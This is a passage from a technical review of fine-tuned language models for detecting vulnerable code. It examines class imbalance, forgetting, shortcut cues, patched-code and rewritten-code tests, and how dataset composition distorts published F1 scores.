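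A team can also train on the data as it is and use the validation set to choose a lower threshold for flagging code as vulnerable. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) found that adjusting the outputs after ordinary training worked as well as weighted training or better, but it tested this on X-rays and photographs. Guo and colleagues got poor results from choosing a threshold on the validation set, and blamed differences between the validation and test data. But CodeBERT's recall also fell to zero on Devign's FFmpeg functions, where the split was random and the validation set had nearly 500 vulnerable examples, so their threshold search may have been at fault.

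None of this helps much if the model cannot rank functions by how suspicious they are. ROC AUC measures that ability independently of the threshold. In Shestov and colleagues' tests, the best focal loss raised it only from 0.858 to 0.873. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025), which tested models on whole commits, found little or no gain from resampling or focal loss. A higher F1 after balanced training may therefore come largely from a lower threshold. The mix of training code matters most for detectors that write only "yes" or "no", because their users have no threshold to adjust.

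### Several tasks at once, and forgetting

Some teams train a model on more than one task. Where a dataset has CWE labels, Zibaeirad and Vieira train the model to decide whether code is vulnerable, to check it for a CWE type named in the prompt, and to rank the likely types. Huang and colleagues train VulLLM to detect, locate and explain vulnerabilities. Training a model to name or locate a flaw is meant to make it use the code that causes the flaw, not just the code's general appearance.

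Training on one narrow task can also damage a model's other abilities, because all tasks share the same parameters. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Devign has no CWE labels, so Zibaeirad and Vieira could use it only for yes/no training. Afterwards, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 49 points less accurate at naming the broad CWE category of kernel flaws from 2025. Some of that drop may come from unusable output rather than lost knowledge, since the same model gave a usable verdict on fewer than 5% of the detection questions. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, got better at naming broad categories after training on Devign. Llama 3.1 also lost accuracy, though less, after training on the four datasets that included CWE tasks.

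Huang and colleagues chose LoRA partly to limit forgetting. Because the original weights stay frozen, removing the added matrices restores the original model. But the Llama model that lost 49 points was trained with LoRA too, so frozen weights do not prevent forgetting while the added matrices are in use. Another defence, in *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information*, is to keep some of the original next-token training:

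total loss = classification loss + γ × next-token loss

A larger γ (separate from the γ in focal loss) preserves more of the model's general ability. Shestov and colleagues argue for leaving out the next-token loss because it can pull the parameters away from the values best for detection.

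## Gains from fine-tuning when the test data resemble the training data

Most researchers test a fine-tuned detector on functions that they collected and labelled in the same way as its training data. In these tests, fine-tuning raises the scores of nearly all open models, often by a lot. The size of the gain depends mostly on how badly the model did before fine-tuning and on how much of the test code is vulnerable. Except in one experiment with GPT-4o, the fine-tuned models have at most 34 billion parameters. The large ones rarely beat fine-tuned models a fiftieth of their size.

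### Ten models on Big-Vul

Sultana and colleagues evaluated their five pairs of general and code-specialised models on balanced data from Big-Vul, whose labels are often wrong. They tested every model with a plain question, with two solved examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning with LoRA. The table shows the F1 scores for detection.

| Model | Kind | Parameters (billions) | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
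|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | General | 8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| CodeLlama | Code | 7 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Gemma | General | 7 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| CodeGemma | Code | 7 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 | General | 7 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Code | 7 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | General | 7 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Codestral | Code | 22 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
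| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 8 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Code | 6.7 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The DeepSeek-R1 in the table is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model of the same name. Fine-tuning raised the average F1 from 0.58 to 0.76, while with worked examples it was 0.56. The models that started lowest gained the most. Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 0.32 to 0.74, but a score as low as 0.32 on balanced data mainly means that the model labelled most functions safe or gave no usable verdict.

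The gains were larger on two three-level rating tasks, severity and access complexity (how hard a flaw is to exploit). The average F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.75 for severity and from 0.29 to 0.76 for access complexity. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three levels were equally common.

Sultana and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "uniformly outperforms" prompting on all tasks and models, but CodeLlama scored slightly higher with the plain question (0.76) than after fine-tuning (0.75), and Gemma and CodeGemma scored slightly higher with worked examples. The two Gemma scores are doubtful, because they put CodeGemma 4 points ahead of Gemma, while elsewhere the paper reports it 9 points behind and gives the pair's average as 0.57. Those figures imply about 0.62 for Gemma and 0.53 for CodeGemma, both well below the fine-tuned scores. Depending on which Gemma scores are right, either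 one model or three did slightly better without fine-tuning. On repair, Llama's CodeBLEU score was 0.37 with worked examples and 0.19 after fine-tuning, although CodeBLEU is a poor measure of whether a fix works.

Code specialisation made little difference. After fine-tuning, the code model was 3 to 7 points ahead in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen pairs, 6 points behind in the Mistral pair and 21 points behind in the DeepSeek pair. The last two are poor comparisons because Codestral has three times as many parameters as Mistral, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 14 months after DeepSeek-Coder.

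### Clues that have nothing to do with the flaw

The commit messages may also partly explain the fine-tuned scores. Sultana and colleagues included them in the fine-tuning data but not in the prompts. If a developer repairs `get_value` and writes "get_value: reject negative index", the untouched functions in the same file, which the dataset labels safe, have the same message. A model can then identify the vulnerable function by checking which function the message names.

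The paper doesn't state whether the fine-tuned models also received commit messages during the test, how many functions the test contained, or how the team separated those functions from the training data. The scores may be too high if the test included the messages, or too low if it left them out, since the models had learned to use them. Running the same models with and without the messages would show how much the messages affect the scores.

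The severity results raise a similar doubt. Functions fixed for the same CVE share a severity rating and usually a commit message. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, a model could output a memorized rating instead of inferring it from the code.

Fine-tuned models can also score higher by using the layout of the code. Yin, Ni and Wang (2024), in *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, retrained LineVul on Big-Vul and got an F1 of 0.90, close to the published 0.91. Removing blank lines and comments from the data made little difference, but trimming the spaces at the start and end of each line cut the F1 to 0.40. The same trimming cut the F1 of UniXcoder, another small code model, from 0.85 to 0.26. A C compiler ignores those spaces, so both models had probably learned a difference in formatting between the vulnerable and safe functions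 in the dataset. Sultana and colleagues describe no such trimming, and their models may have learned the same difference.

### How much of the test code is vulnerable

Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned six models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters on 17,440 trimmed functions, half of them vulnerable. They kept the natural mix in the test set, where about 5% of functions were vulnerable. The fine-tuned models reached an F1 of 0.21 to 0.27. Without fine-tuning, but with three worked examples in the prompt, the same models and some larger ones scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Flagging every function as vulnerable would have scored 0.10.

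Two newer studies tested on even fewer vulnerable functions. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, compared 17 models. They trained on 10,862 PrimeVul functions, half of them vulnerable, and tested on 25,536 C and C++ functions from later commits, of which 646 (2.5%) were vulnerable. In the Lund thesis, Pykälistö and Müller-Uri fine-tuned five models of up to 7 billion parameters on PrimeVul functions covering seven types of memory flaw. About 1% of their test functions were vulnerable.

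All four teams fine-tuned CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters. The last column of the table converts its F1 to a test in which half the code is vulnerable, using

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + FPR)

where R is recall and FPR is the false-positive rate.

| Study | Vulnerable share of test code | F1 from flagging everything | Flaws found | Safe code flagged | F1 | F1 on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
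| Sultana and colleagues | 50% | 0.67 | Not given | Not given | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Yin and colleagues | 5% | 0.10 | 81% | 24% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Li, Qi and colleagues | 2.5% | 0.05 | 63% | 24% | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Pykälistö and Müller-Uri | 1% | 0.02 | 43% | 5% | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The published scores range from 0.12 to 0.75, but when compared on the same basis they range from 0.58 to 0.79. Most of the gap between the high and low published scores therefore comes from the test set. The low scores are the relevant ones for a developer. In Li, Qi and colleagues' test, about one in sixteen of CodeLlama's alarms was correct.

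The mix also explains why the thesis's fine-tuned CodeLlama beat two of the strongest commercial models of spring 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both had an F1 of 0.07 with prompting alone. When flaws are this rare, F1 favors detectors that raise few false alarms. Claude found 67% of the flaws but also flagged about 14% of the safe code. Its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of safe code cleared) was 76%, against 69% for CodeLlama. Pykälistö and Müller-Uri also limited every answer to 30 tokens, which left the commercial models no room to reason.

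### What the model scored before training

A fine-tuned model looks best when compared with a model that can hardly do the task. To give the prompted models a fair chance, Li, Qi and colleagues tried eight prompts, presenting the code in four ways with and without worked examples, and kept each model's best result. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing or always giving the same answer scores 50%.

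| Model | Parameters | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDBERT | 125 million | – | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 billion | 60% | 70% |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 50% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 52% | 69% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 54% | 68% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | – | 67% |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | 51% | 66% |
| WizardCoder | 15 billion | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Not published | 63% | – |
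| GPT-4 | Not published | 60% | – |

Fine-tuning added about 15 points on average across the nine open models tested both with prompting and after fine-tuning. CodeLlama gained 20, because the prompted version had flagged more than 99.9% of the safe functions as vulnerable. The prompted version may have had some ability to rank functions by risk that a yes/no answer couldn't express. If so, fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had. Prompting alone worked much better for GPT-4o mini, which the best fine-tuned model beat by only 8 or 9 points.

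Some of the gain comes from learning to give valid answers. In the thesis, the original DeepSeek-Coder replied ":" or ")" to every question, so its F1 was zero. After fine-tuning it reached 0.09. Together, the five fine-tuned models gave one invalid answer in the whole evaluation. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. The original Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters found 35% of the flaws, and the fine-tuned version found none. Pykälistö and Müller-Uri had trained it on three safe functions for every vulnerable one, and it learned to label nearly everything safe.

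### The mix of training code, and the programming language

The same failure was widespread in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025). They collected functions from security fixes in Python, Java and JavaScript, trained on fixes from before June 2023 and tested on later ones. They prompted five code models of about 7 billion parameters in three ways, and fine-tuned them both to write a verdict and to output a probability. The table shows the best F1 among the five models for each language.

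| Language | Safe training functions per vulnerable one | F1 from flagging everything | Best prompted | Best fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Java | 10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| JavaScript | 2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

On the original Python and Java data, most of the models that wrote a verdict never found a flaw. Zhang and colleagues then removed safe functions from the training data until the two classes were equal in size, and every model then found flaws. Even so, the best Python detector beat the best prompt by only one point. *Beyond the Data* (2026) also found that resampling is not always enough when vulnerable code is very rare.

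Balancing the training data can also lower F1 on a realistic test, even when the detector finds far more flaws. Li, Qi and colleagues trained PDBERT on both the natural mix of flawed and safe code and a balanced one, then tested it on held-out PrimeVul functions. After training on the natural mix, it found 17% of the flaws and flagged under 1% of the safe code, for an F1 of 0.24. After balanced training, it found 80% of the flaws but flagged 23% of the safe code, for an F1 of 0.17.

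Models appear to learn to find vulnerabilities most easily in JavaScript, but the labels may explain this. In Zhang and colleagues' training set, a JavaScript fix changed about 22 functions on average and a Python fix about four. They labelled every changed function vulnerable. It's unlikely that all 22 functions in a typical JavaScript fix were flawed, so the models may have learned what code in large commits tends to look like.

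Fine-tuning also favoured the common types of flaw. The best JavaScript detector, a fine-tuned CodeQwen1.5, found flaws from only 13 of the 43 CWE types in the test set. Most of the types it missed each made up less than 1% of the vulnerable training functions. Zhang and colleagues point out that CodeGemma covered all 43 types without fine-tuning, and suggest that fine-tuning had altered knowledge the models already had. That comparison is weak, because CodeGemma's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 88% of the safe functions, and a detector that flags almost everything will catch some flaws of every type.

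### Small models and large ones

Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters takes far more computing power than fine-tuning one with 125 million, but in most direct comparisons the larger models performed little better. The table compares the best small model (under 250 million parameters) with the best large model in each test. For Zhang and colleagues, it uses the large models trained on balanced data, although the small ones were trained on unbalanced data.

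| Study | Measure | Best small model | Best large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | F1 | 0.34 (SVulD) | 0.27 (DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B) |
| Li, Qi and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 71% (PDBERT) | 70% (DeepSeek-Coder 33B) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Python | F1 | Below 0.11 | 0.21 (DeepSeek-Coder) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Java | F1 | 0.27 (CodeT5+) | 0.27 (CodeLlama) |
| Zhang and colleagues, JavaScript | F1 | 0.46 (GraphCodeBERT) | 0.47 (CodeQwen1.5) |

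Size didn't help consistently among the large models either. In Li, Qi and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-Coder did slightly better with 33 billion parameters than with 6.7 billion, while CodeLlama got worse at each step from 7 to 13 to 34 billion. Li, Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every model, which may have held the large ones back. That rate is normal for training all of a small model's parameters, but other teams typically use a rate five to ten times higher with LoRA.

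Another explanation is that models can learn only a limited amount from single functions with noisy labels, and a small model can learn most of it. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2026) supports this. Its classifier used only classic code metrics, such as a function's length and complexity, and performed about as well as leading language models. When the researchers changed a metric, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount.

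The main evidence for large models comes from *Evaluating large language models for multilingual vulnerability detection at dual granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used 20,165 functions in seven programming languages, about half vulnerable and the rest fixed versions. After fine-tuning, and with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o classified 72% of the functions correctly, compared with 60% for the best small model, CodeT5+. Its accuracy ranged from 66% on Python to 81% on Go. GPT-4o is far larger than any open model in the other tests, but Shu and colleagues found that size was not decisive among the models they tried, and that reasoning models did not do significantly better.

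The way Shu and colleagues split the data may have helped GPT-4o. They divided the functions at random within each language, which can put the two versions of one function in different sets. They also gave GPT-4o worked examples, chosen by retrieving similar functions. If these came from the training set, as is usual, the closest match for a test function would often be its other version, shown with the opposite label. Fine-tuning could then teach the model to reverse the label of any nearly identical example. CodeT5+ was given no examples, so it could not use this shortcut.

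Shu and colleagues also asked the models to find the faulty lines, and GPT-4o again did best, with an F1 of 0.66. They counted as faulty the lines that a fix deleted or changed. This excluded the roughly one-fifth of vulnerable functions whose fixes only added lines, such as a missing check.

Beyond yes/no detection, large fine-tuned code models also beat small ones in Yin and colleagues' tests at rating severity and on several measures of locating flaws. Fine-tuning made StarCoder much more selective. For one nine-line function, the prompted model listed every line as vulnerable, while the fine-tuned model listed only line 4. The small models wrote better descriptions of flaws, largely because the large ones kept generating text after the description should have ended. When Yin and colleagues cut CodeLlama's descriptions off at a sensible point, their overlap with the official CVE text rose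 from 0.37 to 0.63, closer to the 0.73 of CodeT5+.

### Extra training before the labelled examples

Training on a related task before seeing any labelled functions might also improve detectors. PDBERT first learned to predict which statements in a program control others and which pass data to others. It then beat the other four small models in Li, Qi and colleagues' tests by about 3 to 5 points of balanced accuracy. Those four had also trained on code, and two of them on parts of its structure, so the advantage probably comes from learning how statements depend on each other. To find a flaw like the one in `get_value`, a detector has to connect the check on `index` with the line that uses it.

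Wei and colleagues built FineSec, which starts with a pre-training stage meant to give a small model security knowledge, then fine-tunes the model on material distilled by larger models such as GPT-4o, and finally trains it to write reports in a standard form. They applied it to five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on real code from CVEfixes. Most of the models were right about 50% of the time before FineSec and about 60% afterwards. Mistral did best, at 73.3%. Because they compared only the complete system with the original models, the result can't show how much the security pre-training contributed.

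Accuracy is also a poor measure here. About 29% of the functions in the study's CVEfixes data are vulnerable, so if the test kept that mix, a detector that labeled every function safe would be 71% accurate. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 91% on the artificial programs of Juliet and 53% on CVEfixes, so the choice of test code affected the score more than FineSec did.

FineSec made some results worse. Mistral's accuracy on null pointer dereferences (CWE-476) fell from 98% to 84%. Wei and colleagues compared reports from before and after training and found that the trained models focused more on problems that build up slowly, such as memory leaks, and missed some errors in single operations. In one function, the original Mistral reported that a failed memory allocation could lead to a null pointer and a crash. For the same lines, the trained version reported only a possible memory leak.

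## Fine-tuned detectors on patched code, other datasets and rewritten code

A fine-tuned detector can score well on held-out functions from its own dataset by learning what vulnerable functions in that dataset tend to look like. Researchers check for this by testing detectors on the fixed versions of vulnerable functions, on datasets not used in training, and on code rewritten without changing its behaviour. Detectors with up to 8 billion parameters usually flag fixed code almost as often as vulnerable code, and many score close to chance on an unfamiliar dataset. Rewriting the code lowers scores less, usually by a few points.

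### What each test checks

A detector may correctly flag `get_value`, the function that doesn't reject negative indexes, because it detects the missing check or because it flags any short C function that reads from an array.

The patched-code test adds the condition `index >= 0` and asks again. The two versions are nearly identical, so a detector that goes by general appearance will flag both. The other-dataset test uses functions that different people collected from different projects, so formatting habits and other accidental clues in the training data stop helping. The rewriting test keeps the flaw and changes the text around it:

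```c
int fn_x7q(int *array, int len, int kz) {
    /* if (kz >= 0) return 1; */
    if (0) { len = 0; }
    if (kz < len)
        return array[kz];
    return -1;
}
```

The new names, the comment and the branch that never runs don't change what the function does, so a detector that flagged the original should still flag this version.

All of these tests can give misleading results. A fixed function may contain a different flaw, so flagging it is not always a mistake. A new dataset may cover different types of flaw or use different labelling rules. A detector that flags everything gets a perfect score on the rewriting test because its answer never changes.

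### Early results on small code models

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned six small models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on Devign and ran the patched-code and rewriting tests on them. Devign lists the commit behind every function but leaves out the fixed code, so they retrieved it from the histories of FFmpeg and QEMU. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable and half the fixed versions of the same functions. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models.

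| Training data | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.559 | 0.598 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on VulnPatchPairs, and a model that scores lower has flagged the fixed functions more often than the vulnerable ones. CodeBERT did worst, at 0.294, and the best model reached only 0.527. Fixes usually add code, so the models may have scored poorly because they learned to treat longer functions as riskier.

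Training on the pairs helped a little, but the improvement did not carry over to ordinary Devign functions. The pair-trained models scored 0.559 on them, and answering "safe" every time would score about 0.54.

Devign has many wrong labels, so Risse and Böhme checked 100 of its "vulnerable" functions by hand. They confirmed 68, rejected 23 and could not decide on 9. If 23% of the test pairs contained no flaw, a perfect detector would label both versions in those pairs safe and still score about 0.88. Wrong test labels therefore can't explain a score of 0.434.

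For the rewriting test they used ten kinds of edit, plus a random choice among them. When they rewrote only the test code, accuracy on Devign fell by 0.025 on average. That sounds small, but the models were only about 0.11 better than answering "safe" every time, so they lost roughly a fifth of their advantage. Extra whitespace and random new names made almost no difference. Other edits did much more damage to some models:

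- adding a call to a new function that does nothing cost up to 18 points of accuracy;
- pasting code from the training set into a comment cost up to 11 points;
- changing the order of the function's parameters cost up to 11 points.

When Risse and Böhme applied the same edit to the training and test code, the models recovered about two-thirds of the loss. When the training and test edits differed, the loss grew from 0.025 to 0.032 on Devign, and the loss in F1 on another dataset, VulDeePecker, grew from 0.043 to 0.059. Learning to ignore one particular edit had not taught the models to ignore irrelevant text in general. Training on a random mix of edits recovered part of the loss, even for an edit left out of the mix.

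### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

Guo, Patsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Outside the Comfort Zone*, repeated the experiment with larger models. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, Mistral 7B and CodeLlama 7B on 80% of their own balanced dataset of 13,532 C functions. They tested the models on the remaining 20% and on five datasets from other teams. The table shows the share of safe code that each model correctly labelled safe.

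| Test data | CodeBERT | Mistral 7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own dataset | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| Big-Vul functions used to test LineVul | 69% | 25% | 11% |
| PrimeVul | 58% | 22% | 9% |
| Devign | 43% | 9% | 4% |
| Lin2017 | 63% | 8% | 1% |
| Choi2017 | 2% | 27% | 0% |

On the dataset used for fine-tuning, CodeLlama had an F1 of about 0.97, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. On the other five datasets it still found at least 95% of the flaws, but only because it flagged nearly everything. CodeBERT did worst on the fine-tuning dataset but generalised best on four of the other five. Guo, Patsakis and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning lets small models beat larger ones only in the setting they were trained for.

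The dataset was probably too easy because its vulnerable functions were newly collected from projects with CVEs while its safe ones came from DiverseVul, so any difference in style between the two sources would reveal the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because PrimeVul includes functions from DiverseVul and CodeLlama still flagged 91% of PrimeVul's safe code.

Their experiment can't show how much fine-tuning helped, because they gave the original Mistral and CodeLlama models a new classification layer and tested them without training it. That layer starts with random weights, so the untuned models' answers are close to arbitrary.

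Better training data seems to make detectors generalise better. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, built a test called BenchVul, which has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixes for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types. It combines the patched-code and other-dataset tests. Seven researchers checked a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% correct. Li, Bui and colleagues also built a training set, TitanVul, from seven public datasets. They had language models examine each fix and kept 38,863 vulnerable functions whose fixes looked genuine.

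They trained six models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The table gives UniXcoder's results on the 230 C and C++ pairs in BenchVul. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training data | Accuracy on its own held-out data | Accuracy on BenchVul | Flaws found | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.78 | 0.55 | 99% | 88% |
| CVEfixes | 0.71 | 0.62 | 64% | 39% |
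| VulnPatchPairs | 0.60 | 0.52 | 65% | 61% |
| DiverseVul | 0.59 | 0.70 | 81% | 42% |
| PrimeVul | 0.55 | 0.71 | 82% | 40% |
| TitanVul | 0.58 | 0.73 | 56% | 10% |

The model trained on Big-Vul scored best on its own dataset but flagged almost every function in BenchVul, including the fixed ones. The model trained on TitanVul flagged only 10% of the fixed functions, which is unusually good for such a small model. Training on more data of mixed quality did not produce results this good. On the full BenchVul, which covers several programming languages, UniXcoder classified 65% of functions correctly after training on all the public datasets combined, compared with 77% after training on TitanVul.

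BenchVul is probably an easy test, though. After training on TitanVul, at least four of the six models scored higher on BenchVul than on held-out TitanVul functions, where those four had accuracies of 52% to 58%. Where real examples were scarce, Li, Bui and colleagues had language models write the pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. The agent that wrote the fixed versions explained its changes in comments, which would reveal which version was fixed if they stayed in the test. Adding more artificial examples from the same generator to the training data raised UniXcoder's accuracy from 77% to 87%, but some of that gain may come from learning the generator's style.

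### TrapEval: the same flaws with different safe code

When a detector fails on a new dataset, it is hard to know whether the vulnerable code or the safe code caused the trouble. Huang and colleagues designed a framework, TrapEval, to vary only the safe code. They merged DiverseVul, PrimeVul and the C and C++ part of CVEfixes, then built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions:

- V2P ("vulnerable to patch") adds 19,418 fixed versions of those functions;
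- V2N ("vulnerable to normal") adds 19,418 randomly chosen safe functions that have nothing to do with them.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on each dataset with LoRA. The table shows results for models that give only a verdict, with the share of flaws found followed by the share of safe code flagged. They also trained versions that write out their reasoning first, which flagged fixed code less often but missed more flaws.

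| Model | Trained and tested on V2N | Trained on V2N, tested on V2P | Trained and tested on V2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% / 23% | 97% / 94% | 72% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84% / 22% | 98% / 94% | 72% / 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% / 24% | 97% / 94% | 78% / 68% |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 80% / 30% | 97% / 95% | 73% / 68% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84% / 25% | 97% / 95% | 57% / 46% |

All five models appear to distinguish vulnerable code from unrelated safe code well, but when the safe examples are fixed versions of vulnerable code, they flag nearly everything as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues call this the "semantic trap", in which a model learns what kind of function tends to be vulnerable but misses the few tokens that determine whether a particular function is.

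The F1 scores hide how bad this is. Qwen3-8B scored 83.65 on V2N and 72.69 on V2P, which looks like a moderate drop. But F1 depends on p, the share of the test code that is vulnerable, and the published precision (57.96%), recall (97.46%) and false-positive rate (94.38%) are enough to work it out:

p / (1 − p) = precision / (1 − precision) × false-positive rate / recall

p / (1 − p) = (0.5796 / 0.4204) × (0.9438 / 0.9746) = 1.335

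p = 0.572

A detector that flagged every function in this test would therefore have an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) = 0.728, or 72.8. Qwen3-8B scored 72.69 and the other four models scored between 72.39 and 72.86, so none of the five did meaningfully better than flagging everything. On V2N, flagging everything would score about 72.4, and Qwen3-8B's 83.65 was only about 11 points higher.

The jump in recall from 84% to 97% is odd, because the vulnerable functions are meant to be the same in both datasets and a model should give the same verdict on the same function. The two test sets must therefore contain different vulnerable functions. Huang and colleagues put a tenth of each dataset's commits in its test set. If they drew the two splits separately, about nine in ten of the vulnerable functions in the V2P test set were in the V2N training data, labelled "vulnerable". The model would then naturally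 flag the fixed versions too, since they are almost identical, and this would inflate the 94% figure. The models would still be failing to recognise the fixes, because a detector that recognised them would clear the fixed functions even after training on the vulnerable versions.

The many wrong labels in DiverseVul and CVEfixes probably add to the false alarms, because a model trained on them learns to flag harmless code. But mislabelled test functions can't explain the false alarms, since a perfect detector would clear such a function both before and after the patch.

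### Training on the pairs themselves

When the models also trained on fixed code (last column of the table), they became only a little better at telling vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. The gap between the shares of vulnerable and fixed functions they flagged grew from 2 or 3 percentage points to between 5 and 11.

The ranking by F1 is the opposite. Qwen3-8B scored 66.06 on V2P after training on V2P and 72.69 after training on V2N. Huang and colleagues describe the V2N-trained models as doing better in cross-dataset tests, but those models get their higher F1 by flagging everything as vulnerable. The pair-trained models are better at separating vulnerable code from fixed code.

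However, those models failed when the safe code was unrelated to the vulnerable code. When Huang and colleagues tested them on V2N, Qwen3-8B flagged 77% of the vulnerable functions and 75% of the safe ones, and two of the five models flagged safe functions slightly more often than vulnerable ones. A detector that had learned to recognise flaws should do better on this test than on the paired one. The models may instead have learned to recognise traces of patching, such as an extra check near the top of a function, which are little help in judging functions that nobody has patched.

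*PatchCon* (2026) tries to learn more from pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixes by using contrastive learning, which trains a model to give functions similar internal representations if they have the same label and dissimilar ones if they don't. It gives extra weight to separating a vulnerable function from its own fix. It also argues for measuring whether a detector gives the vulnerable version a higher probability of being vulnerable than the fixed one, since this doesn't depend on the tester's choice of threshold.

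### What fine-tuning added

Huang and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because it can reason step by step without further training. They compared the model in that mode with a version they had fine-tuned to explain its reasoning. The fine-tuned version's F1 was 29.5 points higher on V2N and 15.9 points higher on V2P.

| Test | Version | Flaws found | Safe code flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2N | Untuned | 27% | 20% | 37.92 |
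| V2N | Fine-tuned on V2N | 61% | 27% | 67.43 |
| V2P | Untuned | 28% | 25% | 38.43 |
| V2P | Fine-tuned on V2P | 49% | 43% | 54.33 |

On V2N, the fine-tuned model found more than twice as many flaws as the untuned one and raised only slightly more false alarms, so the gain is real. On V2P, nearly all of the gain comes from flagging more code. The untuned model flagged vulnerable functions 3 percentage points more often than fixed ones, and the fine-tuned model flagged them 6 points more often. Both F1 scores on V2P are well below the 72.8 a model would score by flagging every function.

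### Small fixes and large ones

A model that compares surface text should distinguish two versions of a function more easily when the fix changed a lot of code. To test this, Huang and colleagues rebuilt V2P from complete pairs, fine-tuned the models again and grouped the test pairs by CodeBLEU similarity. Qwen3-8B classified 54% of the functions correctly in the most similar pairs (above 0.95) and 64% in the least similar (0.75 to 0.80). The other four models showed the same general trend.

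Similarity only weakly predicts whether a model is right about any single function, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.07 across the five models. For Qwen3-8B, at −0.07, similarity accounts for about half a percent of the variation in whether it is right. The correlations are statistically significant mainly because the test has thousands of functions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-line fix is harder for anyone to spot, including a human expert, so the trend doesn't show that the models rely on the amount of changed text. The low accuracy matters more, because over two-fifths of the test functions belong to the most similar group, where the models were right 51% to 54% of the time.

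### Rewriting and model size

Huang and colleagues also rewrote every test function in seven ways: renaming the parameters, renaming the function, inserting code that can never run, adding comments containing random code or text, adding spaces, adding line breaks, and appending an unused function. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. On V2N, the models had scored only 6 to 11 points higher than a detector that flags every function, so a loss of that size removes much of their advantage.

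Other teams also found that rewriting code hurts detection, though not always in the same way. In tests by Li, Qi and colleagues, most models did worse on vulnerable code rewritten to behave identically, but they coped fairly well when abstract symbols replaced the original words, so they depend on more than vocabulary. *LLMxCPG* (2025) gives its detector only the lines relevant to a possible flaw. On PrimeVul, rewriting lowered that detector's precision and raised its recall, which suggests that it flagged more code when the code looked unfamiliar. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools with its own experiments, compared six language models with a fine-tuned UniXcoder and found that accuracy on the original code did little to predict which models would withstand rewriting.

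All five TrapEval models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues expect larger ones to fall into the same trap, but they did not test any. Li, Qi and colleagues saw little benefit from size up to 34 billion parameters, though their test mixed vulnerable functions with mostly unrelated safe code. Far larger models tell more pairs apart, as Pinzger and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 show, so language models in general are capable of distinguishing vulnerable code from patched code.

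## Fine-tuned detectors on vulnerabilities newer than the model

Security teams want detectors that find flaws nobody has reported yet. Researchers approximate this with post-cutoff tests, which avoid contamination by using only vulnerabilities published after the model's training data end. Fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters mostly do badly on these tests. On Linux kernel flaws from 2025, 15 fine-tuned versions of open models did no better than guessing at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. In other tests, a few small detectors still did slightly better than guessing.

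### A benchmark of Linux kernel flaws

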